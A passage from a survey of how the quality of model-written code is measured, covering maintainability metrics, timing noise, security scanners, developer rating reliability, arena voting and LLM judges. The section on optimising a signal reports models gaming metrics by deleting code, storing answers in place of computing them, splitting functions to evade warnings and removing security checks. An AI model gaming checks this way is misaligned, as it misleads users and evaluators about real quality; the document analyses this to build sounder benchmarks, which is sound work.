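CIFE's joint score avoids this by requiring success on everything, but it treats a solution that misses one minor constraint the same as one that fails completely. Separate scores lose less information. Kadam never combines the dimensions, and found that across thirteen current models, maintainability and security improved with general capability but efficiency did not. An average could have shown steady progress and hidden the lack of improvement in efficiency.

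### Similarity to a reference edit

Some qualities are hard to measure directly. *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models edit existing code to improve its speed, use of resources, maintainability or security. Many of the tasks come from real changes to Android apps, and measuring memory or battery use would require setting up a suitable device and operating system for each app. For these tasks, *NoFunEval* instead uses DiffBLEU, which scores how closely a model's edit resembles the developer's.

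This penalises good alternatives. Suppose the reference edit speeds up `f` by adding a set of values already seen, as in `find_duplicates`. A model could instead count how often each value occurs and return those that occur more than once. That version would be about as fast, but it would score low because its text would have little in common with the reference. The early text-overlap measures that unit tests replaced had the same weakness.

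For maintainability and security, Singhal and colleagues multiply DiffBLEU by the result from CodeQL, a static analyser. An edit gets zero if CodeQL still reports the original problem, and otherwise gets its DiffBLEU similarity score. If they used CodeQL alone, a model could pass by deleting the code, which would remove any warning. But under the combined score, a valid fix with a similarity of 0.4 receives only 40% of the marks.

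To defend the measure, Singhal and colleagues compared DiffBLEU with CodeQL's results across all the models. The average correlation was 0.908 for maintainability and 0.719 for security. They suggest that the security figure is lower because programmers can often fix a vulnerability in several ways. Models with higher similarity scores also tend to remove more warnings, but these correlations do not show that a low score for a particular edit means the edit is bad. The comparison also excludes response time and resource use, for which DiffBLEU is the only measure.

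For SWE-NFI, Xue and colleagues built 188 tasks from merged pull requests and wrote 92 rules that static analysis can check, such as a maximum cyclomatic complexity of 10. An agent's score is the percentage of relevant rules that its code satisfies, minus the percentage that the original code satisfied. They score the developer's version the same way, so an agent can match the developer's score with completely different code.

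The rules can still miss improvements. The developers' versions scored an average of only 1.5 higher on the structure of the logic, apparently in percentage points. This category has 14 rules, so that is about one extra rule satisfied for every five tasks. Either the developers changed little that these rules cover, or much of what they improved does not affect the score.

### Scoring all code or only correct code

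COMPASS scores the quality of every solution, including those that don't work, so failing code can outscore working code. This is clearest on `even_sums_game`, one of the four problems where o4-mini-high's quality score was very low. The o4-mini-high solutions passed every test and averaged 45.9 for quality, while Claude Opus 4's passed 11.8% of the correctness tests and averaged 87.8. Code that leaves out the hard part of a problem can easily be shorter and simpler than code that solves it, so the quality scores may favor solutions that fail.

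RACE's Maintainability Index has the same fault. CodeLlama-34B-Python has the highest index of all 28 models, 85.3, though its code worked on only 2% of those tasks. The best model overall, o1-mini, has the lowest index, 64.4. The overall RACE score averages the four dimensions, so the index contributes 10.7 of CodeLlama-34B-Python's 23.6 points.

RACE's readability score counts only solutions that work, so a model that solves few problems cannot score high on readability. Zheng and colleagues report correlations above 0.85 between readability and correctness and conclude that readability is a critical indicator of overall quality, but some of that correlation comes from the scoring rule. In COMPASS, where the quality score ignores correctness, the correlation between the two is only 0.089. Meaden and colleagues take this as evidence that quality is a separate dimension from correctness,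 although a score that measured nothing would also show a low correlation.

NoFunEval uses a compromise to score running speed. If a model's edit breaks the program or slows it down, Singhal and colleagues discard the edit and record the speed of the original code, which counts as no improvement. Every model then gets a score on every task, and broken code earns no credit. However, the score does not distinguish between a model that broke the program and one that left it alone, a difference that would matter to a user.

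SWE-NFI excludes broken code from its quality scores and reports separately how often agents preserved the program's behaviour. The best agent did so in 70.0% of its valid outputs. Because agents fail on different tasks, their quality scores cover different sets of code. An ambitious restructuring that breaks something is left out of the average, while a trivial change that breaks nothing is counted. Comparing agents only on tasks where all of them kept the program working would be fairer, but it would leave out many of the hardest tasks.

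## Do the automatic scores measure quality?

A benchmark that scores code by complexity, running time or scanner warnings is only as good as those measures. Several studies have compared them with other evidence. Efficiency measures agree with that evidence most closely, provided that the test inputs are demanding, while maintainability measures agree least because most of them mainly measure code length.

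### Maintainability measures and code length

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity often disagree on which code is easier to maintain, although they should usually agree if both track maintainability. One comparison was between code that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote directly and code that it wrote through MapCoder, a system in which several LLM agents divide up the work. Wang and colleagues then changed the requirements, had GPT-4o-mini adapt each program, and recorded how often at least one of five attempts was correct. The first figure in each cell is for the direct code and the second for MapCoder's.

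| Problem set | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 63.3, 67.8 | 5.10, 5.98 | 35.5%, 30.5% |
| CodeContests | 57.8, 66.1 | 6.06, 7.32 | 24.2%, 25.0% |
| xCodeEval | 56.1, 63.6 | 6.44, 8.15 | 23.4%, 15.6% |

A higher index is supposed to mean better code and a higher complexity worse code, so the two measures contradict each other on all three sets. This can happen because the index depends far more on code length than on branching.

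Wang and colleagues conclude that static measures fail to reflect maintainability, but their full results are more mixed. They tested 17 combinations of models and methods. If the measures are valid, success after a change should correlate negatively with complexity and positively with the index. It does on CodeContests and xCodeEval, which consist of competition problems. The rank correlations there are −0.77 and −0.68 for complexity, and 0.60 and 0.23 for the index. On APPS, which also includes easier problems, both signs are reversed, with correlations of 0.26 for complexity and −0.33 for the index. This may be because success after a change also depends on whether the first program worked. DeepSeek-V3, for example, wrote more complex code than GPT-4o-mini on APPS but solved 66% of the original problems, compared with 44%. The measures carry some information, but a benchmark cannot rely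 on them to correlate with maintainability in the expected direction.

Much of that information may be length. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three older families of models wrote from the same descriptions. The study ran static analysers on all the code and tested whether complexity predicted how many defects they reported.

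In human-written Java, cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index had little correlation with reported defects once Improta and colleagues controlled for the number of lines, which amounts to comparing code of similar length. The correlation shrank from about 0.49 to 0.13 for cyclomatic complexity and from about −0.51 to −0.01 for the Maintainability Index. Length matters because longer code has more places for something to go wrong and also tends to be more complex. For security warnings, no measure had an adjusted correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language, whether people or models had written the code, so counting lines would have predicted the warnings almost as well.

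*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports a similar result for software built around language models. Of 52 candidate measures, 42 added no information beyond code size. Of the other ten, eight count how many distinct parts a program has.

Improta and colleagues' study counted analyser warnings as defects, but these warnings are an imperfect measure. Nearly half the warnings about human-written Python (202,259 of 429,247) came from a single rule against using parts of a program that its author marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break that rule on purpose. Some of the Java warnings are about complexity, so part of the original correlation came from comparing complexity with itself.

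The study therefore cannot show that developers find complex code as easy to work with as simple code of the same length. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code that suggests otherwise. It tested cognitive complexity, a newer measure that gives extra weight to nested code. People tended to take longer to read code with higher scores and to find it harder to understand, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

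The index's dependence on length is a particular problem when comparing models with people. In Improta and colleagues' data, Python functions averaged 12.8 lines when written by people and 6.6 when written by AI. The AI-written code scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index, depending on the language. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions were shorter largely because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks, so they do not treat the higher scores as a sign of better engineering. A benchmark that used the index would give models higher scores for leaving these things out.

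The bias may be smaller for newer models. Improta and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, chosen from those where the older models' code had triggered many warnings. Its functions were 99% as long as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C.

### Correctness and structure in C#

Another test of a quality score is whether it adds anything to correctness. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) had four models solve 85 HumanEval problems in C#. They combined correctness, complexity, nesting, naming and other good practices into a quality score, and found a correlation of 0.075 between that score and correctness. They concluded that correctness and structural quality are independent.

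The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Only 16 of the 340 solutions failed, so correctness varied too little to show much about how it relates to quality. Correctness is also one of the five parts of the quality score, so the correlation is not between two separate measures. The similarly low correlation in COMPASS is better evidence, because its quality score excludes correctness and its models failed more often.

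In the C# study, when two models solved the same problems, the complexity of their solutions correlated at between 0.63 and 0.69. Much of a solution's complexity therefore comes from the problem, so comparing models by average complexity is fair only when they have solved the same problems.

### Running time and instruction counts

Running time measures time efficiency more directly. But the same program takes a different amount of time on each run, because other software also uses the processor and reading data sometimes takes longer.

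In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran solutions to programming-contest problems five times each. Running times varied by 12% on average, while the number of instructions the processor executed varied by 0.03%. They attribute most of the timing noise to programs that read large inputs. With this much noise, a single timing of each program is not enough to establish that one is 5% faster than the other.

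Instruction counts are the better choice for many benchmarks. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the counts had a correlation of at least 0.96 with running time. However, a program that runs faster because it spends less time waiting for the disk or memory may execute just as many instructions, so the count would not show the improvement.

### Efficiency tests with inputs that are too small

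Precise measurement doesn't help if the test is too easy. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Le and colleagues ran each one 30 times on the benchmark's own tests and found the supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11%.

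To find out why, they examined 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99 of them, the "fast" solution contained no change that should affect speed, and in 15 of those the two solutions were identical. In the remaining 209, the fast solution used a better method, but the tests did not reveal it.

One of these tasks is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three. The fast one goes through pairs and uses a set to check whether the number that would bring the sum to zero has already appeared. For 1,000 numbers, it tries up to about 500,000 pairs instead of 166 million groups of three. But the longest list in the benchmark's tests has six numbers, which make only 20 groups of three, so both solutions finish almost instantly.

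In calculating the 6.11% figure, Le and colleagues counted a fast solution as no faster if it failed tests that the ordinary one passed, or if either ran out of time. Most of the tasks come from EffiBench, whose fast solutions were written by an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But leaving out EffiBench raises the share only to 7.1%. Even on EvalPerf, which was designed to use demanding inputs, the share is just 13.6%.

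Harder tests reveal some of the speed differences that the original tests miss. Le and colleagues had language models write new tests for 1,345 of the tasks that had shown no difference, and about a quarter of the fast solutions then proved significantly faster. Larger inputs help, but a good efficiency test also needs inputs that trigger a program's particular weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that some versions of the sorting method quicksort are much slower on a list in reverse order than on a shuffled list of the same length.

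Speed benchmarks built from large projects can also be unreliable. Kadam cites a study that replayed the official human-written speed improvements from three such benchmarks on four types of machine. The improvements met the benchmark's standard every time in 411 of 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, but in only 39 of 102 GSO tasks and 11 of 140 SWE-Perf tasks. If the official answer passes on one machine and fails on another, a model's score depends partly on which machine runs the benchmark.

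### Security scanners

Many security benchmarks use scanners, static analysers that look for patterns associated with vulnerabilities. A scanner might warn about any program that builds a database command from text a user typed, because an attacker could type a command of their own. It doesn't check whether the attack would work, so the warning is a false alarm if an earlier line made the text safe. Scanners also miss any weakness that their rules don't describe.

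Scanners disagree widely. In one study that Kadam cites, the scanner Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a collection of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same programs. CodeQL's lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because in another study it found only 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand. In a third study, a scanner for C and C++ gave a warning on 52% of code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant.

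Broken code can also look secure. In Improta and colleagues' comparison of human-written and model-written code, Qwen2.5-Coder had the fewest security warnings in C. But 16% of its C samples were empty or malformed, and the scanner could not report problems in code it could not read.

### Attacks and joint scores

CWEval and BaxBench check security by running the code instead of using scanners. CWEval, named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security flaws, uses expert-written tests for particular flaws. BaxBench has models write the server side of web applications and then attacks the result.

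Suppose a function should return a file from a public folder when a user supplies its name. An ordinary test calls it with `report.txt` and checks the contents. A security test calls it with `../passwords.txt`, where `..` means "go up one folder", and checks that the function refuses. A function that opens whatever path it receives passes the first test and fails the second. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a warning because it proves that the vulnerability is real. A failed attack proves less, since someone else might find an attack that the experts did not think of.

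A function that rejects every request would pass the security test but be useless. Benchmarks therefore have to score security and correctness together, by counting only programs that both work and resist attack.

Separate percentages for working and secure programs cannot replace a joint score. If seven of ten programs work and seven are secure, anywhere from four to seven could be both. CWEval's measure, func-sec@k, uses the pass@k formula but defines c as the number of samples that pass both functional and security tests. BaxBench's equivalent measure is sec_pass@k.

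Whether a method appears to improve code can depend on the score used. Kadam cites a study of techniques for making models write more secure code, many of which cut the share of programs that were both working and secure by more than half. Kadam also found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects.

### Kadam's comparison of improvement techniques

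The weaknesses of these measures matter most when researchers use them to show that a technique improves code. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, published between July 2021 and October 2026, only 70 measured any quality dimension other than the one they were trying to improve. For nearly three in ten of the techniques with a reported improvement, the studies didn't report the effect on correctness. These counts are approximate because a language model extracted the results for Kadam to review. An engineer who rechecked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded directions of effect.

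Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models, one closed and three with publicly available weights. The techniques included asking for better code, planning first, having the model criticise its own work, and using a second agent as a reviewer. Many techniques call a model several times, so they may do better than a single attempt just because they get more tries. To compare them fairly, Kadam gave each technique the same budget of four, eight or sixteen calls.

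The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n separate solutions and a program selects one based heavily on a static analyser's warnings. Kadam scored the results with the analyser's counts and with measures not used in the selection: cyclomatic complexity, two LLM judges, CWEval and BaxBench.

On those other measures, best-of-n matched or beat prompting, planning, self-criticism, the reviewer agent and retrieval of relevant material in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons. Much of the benefit reported for these techniques therefore seems to come from the extra attempts.

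In an analyser loop, the model receives the analyser's report, revises its code and repeats the process. The loop produced fewer warnings than best-of-n but did not beat it on any other measure, and one of the judges rated the loop's code lower for every model. Additional training also did better only on the analyser's counts. The judge's rating is not conclusive, since judges have their own biases, but the lack of improvement on CWEval and BaxBench supports it.

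The loop also reduced correctness for the two models that were most often right on the first attempt, lowering their HumanEval+ scores by up to 9.94 percentage points even though the revised code had to pass the public tests. No technique detectably changed correctness on problems from contests held after the models' training data ended. Kadam therefore attributes much of the loss to HumanEval+ itself, whose problems the models have probably seen and can nearly all solve.

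In a larger comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. By the point estimates, 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n, only one was clearly better and 22 were clearly worse. With 66 techniques and 95% intervals, chance alone would produce one or two apparent winners. Some techniques might do better on a different model, but the result is strong reason to distrust improvements measured against a single attempt.

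### How optimising a signal corrupts it

The analyser loop's results fit a more general problem. A measure can be a reasonable sign of quality in ordinary code but stop being one when a model optimises for it.

Suppose an analyser warns about any function with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. A model writes a function with 11 decisions, so its complexity is 12. To remove the warning, the model splits the function at an arbitrary point and passes nine variables from the first half to the second. The halves have six and five decisions, so their complexities are 7 and 6. The warning disappears and the tests still pass. But a reader still has to follow the same 11 decisions, now spread over two functions, and also keep track of the nine variables.

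A lack of warnings is some evidence of clear code, because programmers who write clearly tend to produce short, simple functions. Once a model has been optimised to avoid warnings, their absence may only show that it kept revising until they stopped.

Kadam's review reports that some systems got a perfect maintainability score by deleting code, and others improved their timing results by storing answers instead of computing them. Human reviewers rejected some security fixes that had passed CodeQL's analysis. In one study, adding a static analyser as a checkpoint raised the rate of hidden damage to the code's security from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules did not detect when the model removed protective checks.

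Selection can have a similar effect without any revision. If 16 copies of the same program are each timed once, with random noise of 12% that follows a bell curve, the fastest copy will on average appear 21% faster than the typical one. Anyone who keeps that copy and reports its original time will report an improvement that does not exist. Kadam found that efficiency techniques reduced running time without reducing instruction counts in about half the cases. Some of those gains may be real, since instruction counts don't include time spent waiting, but this kind of selection could produce the same result.

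Timing the chosen program again would expose the error, because the lucky noise would not repeat. Running the analyser again on the divided function would still produce no warning, and a second analyser with a similar rule would miss the problem too. Finding it takes a different kind of evidence, such as how long developers need to modify the code. For each dimension, a benchmark therefore needs at least one measure that the model or technique has not been optimised for.

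In one of the more successful analyser loops in Kadam's review, GPT-4o revised its code over ten rounds in response to warnings from Bandit and another analyser, and kept a revision only if it did at least as well on a combined score that included tests. The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.1% to 13.4%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 36.7% to 46.6%. Bandit's warnings were part of what the loop was trying to reduce, and the tests measure whether the code works, so neither figure is independent evidence of better security. Attacks on the finished programs would have provided that evidence. In Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques, those aimed at security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure.

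## How are human quality labels collected, and how far do developers agree?

Developers' judgements are the usual check on automatic scores for readability and maintainability, but developers often disagree. For example, maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. One developer's readability rating predicts another's poorly, although the average of ten or more ratings is much more reliable. Developers agree more when they run two programs and choose the one they prefer.

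### How a labelling study works

Much of the research on readability uses two datasets, which *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) describes. For the older one, from 2008, Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer had 120 people, mostly computer science students, rate the same 100 snippets of Java code. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues later had nine computer science students rate 200 snippets. Both datasets use a scale from 1 (highly unreadable) to 5 (highly readable).

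The choice of code limits what the ratings can measure. Buse and Weimer used fragments built around three consecutive simple statements. Some of these fragments lack closing brackets and would not compile. Scalabrino and colleagues used whole methods (functions that belong to a class) from four open-source projects. Raters can judge from a three-statement fragment whether names and layout are clear, but not whether a program is well organised. The snippets also need to vary in quality, because raters would struggle to agree on how to rank programs that are about equally readable. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise medical researchers to use at least 30 varied items and at least three raters.

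Studies often use students as raters, partly because working developers are hard to recruit. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, advertised a developer survey on LinkedIn. One post drew more than 50,000 views, but only ten people responded. Researchers may also screen volunteers. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, asked potential interviewees to state their years of experience and rate their own skill, and excluded anyone whose two answers were inconsistent.

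Asking developers whether code is valuable also produces different labels from asking whether it is correct. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), 49 experienced programmers often considered code valuable even though it failed its unit tests. How much they valued it depended partly on the effort of editing it.

A broad word such as "readable" can mean different things to different raters, so some researchers divide it into narrower questions. Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, who compared three snippets at a time and explained what made two of them alike and the third different. The team drew 12 aspects of readability from their answers, including naming, nesting, length and whether the code's goal is clear. Cognition had maintainers write the rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, for FrontierCode.

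Researchers then combine the ratings, usually by averaging or voting. Averaging helps because one rater's errors tend to cancel another's. In *Better Together*, a study of how consistently people grade intelligence reports, the reliability of the average (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.50 with two raters to 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen.

Turning a snippet's average score into a label such as "readable" also requires a cut-off. Buse and Weimer found that their averages formed two clusters and put the cut-off between them. Scalabrino and colleagues used the average score of the whole set as the cut-off, so "unreadable" in their data means only less readable than the average snippet.

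### How disagreement limits a grader

Koo and Li define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the true readability of four programs is 2, 2, 4 and 4, meaning the average scores that a very large group of developers would give them. Two raters each miss by one point on every program:

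| Program | True score | Rater A | Rater B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The true scores have a variance of 1, and so do each rater's errors, so each rater's reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A grader that gave exactly the true scores would have a correlation of only 0.71 with either rater. In general, such a grader's expected correlation with a rater is at most the square root of the rater's reliability.

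Averaging raises this ceiling. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.67, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average rises to 0.82. An LLM judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with one developer's ratings could therefore be near the ceiling or far below it, depending on how reliable that developer's ratings are. A judge can exceed the ceiling only if it shares the raters' errors, such as overrating code with long comments.

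### Two studies of model-written Java

Sergeyuk and colleagues had 390 Java developers rate 120 programs written by ChatGPT. Their agreement on readability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.14, far below 0.67, the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was also low within each experience group, at 0.04 for beginners, 0.10 for intermediate developers and 0.16 for advanced developers. A follow-up, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024), reported agreement of 0.78 among ten developers.

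| | Survey of 390 developers | Study of ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | From many companies | All from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools |
| Programs | 120, with about seven per developer | 30, all rated by every developer |
| Question on readability | Yes or no | Five-point scale |
| Statistic | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) |
| Agreement | 0.14 | 0.78 |

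The statistics may explain most of the contrast. The ICC can estimate the reliability of either a single rater or the average of all the raters, and Sergeyuk and colleagues do not state which form they used. If 0.78 is the reliability of the average of ten developers, the formula above implies that a single developer's reliability is only about 0.26. This reading is more likely because individual ratings in older readability datasets correlated at about 0.5 with the average rating, which corresponds to a single-rater reliability of about 0.25.

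The yes-or-no question could explain much of the remaining difference between 0.26 and 0.14. Two developers who would give a program 3 and 4 out of 5 nearly agree, but they might give opposite answers when asked whether it is readable. If opinions follow a bell curve, splitting them at the midpoint reduces a reliability of 0.26 to about 0.17. A lopsided split reduces it further, and the survey's split was lopsided. Most raters called 93 programs readable and only 16 unreadable, with no clear majority on the other 11.

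The survey's ratings are much more reliable when averaged. Each program received about 23 ratings. By the same arithmetic, if one rating has a reliability of 0.14, the average of 23 has a reliability of 0.79, almost the same as the figure for the ten developers.

Sergeyuk and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that the ten developers may have had similar views about how to write code because they had worked on a shared codebase. This is plausible, but similar years of experience cannot be the reason, since the developers had anywhere from one or two years to more than ten. The team also suspects that missing ratings distorted the survey's alpha. Alpha allows for missing ratings but, unlike some forms of the ICC, it counts a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank the programs identically.

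Separating these explanations would require a group of developers from one company and a group from many companies to rate the same programs on the same scale. If 0.78 is indeed the figure for a single developer, shared conventions matter a great deal, and labels from one company's staff may not apply elsewhere.

Narrower questions did not always produce more agreement. Among the ten developers, the ICC was 0.81 for whether the code separated its functions logically and 0.80 for nesting, but 0.67 for naming and 0.53 for the use of familiar patterns. For the visual balance of coloured blocks in the editor it was −0.03, probably because the developers did not understand the question.

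The survey also tested four older tools that predict readability, trained mostly on ratings by students. The best, by Scalabrino and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.325 with the majority's labels, and the other three were between −0.04 and 0.03. Disagreement among the raters does little to explain the low correlations, because a reliability of 0.79 would allow a correlation of up to about 0.89. The measured correlations are rough estimates, because only 16 programs were labelled unreadable.

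### Predicting one developer's ratings

Developers may disagree partly because their tastes differ. For example, one may like short code that another finds cryptic. Averaging their ratings treats these differences as error, but a model could instead learn what each developer prefers. Vitale and colleagues tested whether a model could learn these preferences from the Buse–Weimer and Scalabrino datasets, after reducing the five-point scale to "unreadable", "neutral" and "readable".

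A grader that must give every developer the same answer does best by choosing the most common label for each snippet. This matched individual developers' labels 64% of the time in Scalabrino's data and 47% in Buse and Weimer's. The 64% may be slightly too high, because each student's own rating was one of only nine used to determine the most common label.

They then gave GPT-4o three of a developer's ratings as examples and had it predict the others. It did no better than Scalabrino's older program, which makes the same prediction for every developer. On Scalabrino's data, GPT-4o had an average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 0.38, compared with 0.39 for the older program. On Buse and Weimer's data, it averaged at most 0.35, compared with 0.37. Three examples may be too few to learn someone's taste, and current models might make better use of them.

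Inconsistent ratings would also limit any such model. Vitale and colleagues examined 384 pairs of ratings from each dataset, with each pair given by a single developer. They looked for any difference between the two snippets that could justify the scores, even one they disagreed with. They found no justification for 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's data and 23% from Scalabrino's. In one pair, a developer had rated one snippet neutral and the other readable, although their structure was very similar.

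These contradictions suggest that much of the disagreement is noise, which averaging reduces and no personalised model could predict. But deciding whether a rating has a justification is itself subjective. A more direct test would be to have developers rate the same code twice, some weeks apart, and measure how often their two ratings agree.

### PairEval and a structured code review

Newer studies collect labels for qualities beyond readability. *Beyond Pass@k*, presented at ICML in 2026, introduced PairEval, a set of 1,800 coding tasks with review annotations from 120 developers. Each task comes with a profile of a developer's preferred style, so the benchmark allows for some differences in taste. Its Human-Centric Composite Score combines readability, adherence to that style and ease of review.

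The composite score had a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1 across only six models, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.99. The true relationship could be loose, or the two scores could rank models almost identically. The correlation is also between model averages, so it doesn't show whether a correct program is usually easier to review than an incorrect one.

An experiment with human reviewers provides better evidence for the score. They took 28% less time to review code that had been optimised for the score, and their rate of finding defects was 15 percentage points higher. The higher rate makes it unlikely that they were faster because they checked less carefully.

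Szych and Schwerk based their survey on an ordinary code review. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. Ten developers rated one program per model on 14 statements, such as "It would be easy to test this code", and chose the program they would most like to work with. Six chose Claude's, four chose DeepSeek's and none chose GPT-4.1's.

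Szych and Schwerk suggest that developers may prefer well-structured code even if it is less correct, because Claude's program beat DeepSeek's by six votes to four despite passing only two of the seven tests, while DeepSeek's passed five. The vote is too small to support this. If developers had no preference between the two, a split at least this uneven would still occur about three times in four. The rejection of GPT-4.1's program is more convincing, because if ten people chose at random among three programs, the chance that none would pick a particular one is less than 2%. But the survey compared only one program from each model, which may not represent the model's usual work. Claude's program was not its most correct attempt, although the study's rule was to use the attempt that passed the most tests.

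The written comments were more informative than the vote. Developers complained that GPT-4.1's program hard-coded settings that a user should have been able to change. The static analyser had given all the programs its top grade for maintainability.

### Votes on running programs

In crowd voting, users compare programs instead of rating them on a scale. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a website where a user describes a program and two anonymous models write it. The site runs both versions, and the user can try them and edit the code before voting for one, a tie or "both bad". It shows the two results at the same time so that a faster model gains no advantage. In five months, the site collected more than 14,000 coding conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models using 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user made at least two requests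 and the code ran.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

probability that model i beats model j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. The calculated strengths are the ones that best fit all the votes.

To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original choices. One agreed with the original voters on 80.4% of the comparisons (kappa 0.61) and the other on 86.0% (kappa 0.72). The two programmers agreed with each other on 83.2% (kappa 0.67).

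These results are much better than a single readability rating is likely to achieve. Choosing between two programs removes the problem of strict and lenient raters, since someone who dislikes both can still prefer one. Running the programs also makes many differences obvious. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a game that starts over one that shows a blank screen.

But this also means the votes mostly measure how a program behaves and looks. More than a third of the requests were for web design, and another 16% were for games. In 72% of the recorded sessions, users interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a broken button, but not to find a security flaw or learn whether the code would be easy to change. Voters could also compare efficiency and maintainability separately, but these questions were optional, and the main ranking uses only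 the overall vote.

The ranking is also purely relative. Zhuo and colleagues count "both bad" as a tie, so two useless programs affect the ranking in the same way as two excellent ones. A model can therefore rank first without writing good code.

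## How does an LLM judge grade code, and can it tell right from wrong?

An LLM judge is much cheaper than a panel of developers, and unlike a static analyser, it can consider whether the code does what the task requires. The best judges are good at choosing the correct one of two short programs, but much less reliable at deciding whether a single piece of code is correct, especially when it belongs to a large project.

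### The parts of a judge

Every judge receives a task and some code. Some judges also receive a reference solution, test results or an error message. This extra material makes judging easier but is often unavailable. For example, newly written code usually has no reference solution.

In pointwise judging, the model scores one solution on its own. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two. A pointwise judge might give `f` a 2 out of 5 for readability and `find_duplicates` a 5, while a pairwise judge would only pick `find_duplicates`. Pairwise verdicts, like the votes in BigCodeArena, can rank models but don't show whether any of the code is good enough to use.

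Most judges also have a rubric, which can be a single question ("Is this code correct?") or a list of criteria with a definition for each score. Some judges answer immediately and others write an analysis first. "Thinking" models do this by default because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

Finally, a program has to extract the verdict from the judge's text, and this sometimes fails. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues got no usable verdict from the small model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on 22% of Python functions, compared with fewer than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. Identical code also sometimes received different verdicts in separate calls to the same kind of judge, according to *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026).

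### Two early designs: ICE-Score and CodeJudge

In *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to read a problem, compare the code with it, and grade the code from 0 to 4 for either usefulness or functional correctness. For usefulness, 0 means that the code is irrelevant, 2 that it needs significant changes, and 4 that it solves the problem.

Zhuo checked the usefulness scores against ratings from experienced developers, who had graded short Python programs by five models. The comparison used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of program pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. ICE-Score averaged 0.556, which would mean the same order for 78% of pairs if there were no ties. The best older measure, which compares code with a reference solution, averaged 0.505.

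For correctness, Zhuo compared the scores with test results in four programming languages. The average tau was only 0.336, compared with 0.253 for the best older measure. ICE-Score was therefore an improvement, but a weak substitute for running the code.

*CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) splits grading into two steps. The model first lists what the task requires, works through the code's logic and reports anything missing. It then uses its report to decide whether the code is correct.

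CodeJudge can also give partial credit. The model looks for eight types of error, each with a fixed severity: a missing import is negligible, an unhandled edge case is small, a logic error is major and a call to an undefined function is fatal. A formula then calculates the score, so the model doesn't choose a number. In one example, the task was to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. Without a reference solution, ICE-Score gave 2 out of 4 both to a function that did nothing and to one that missed only one step. CodeJudge gave them 0 and 0.5 out of 1.

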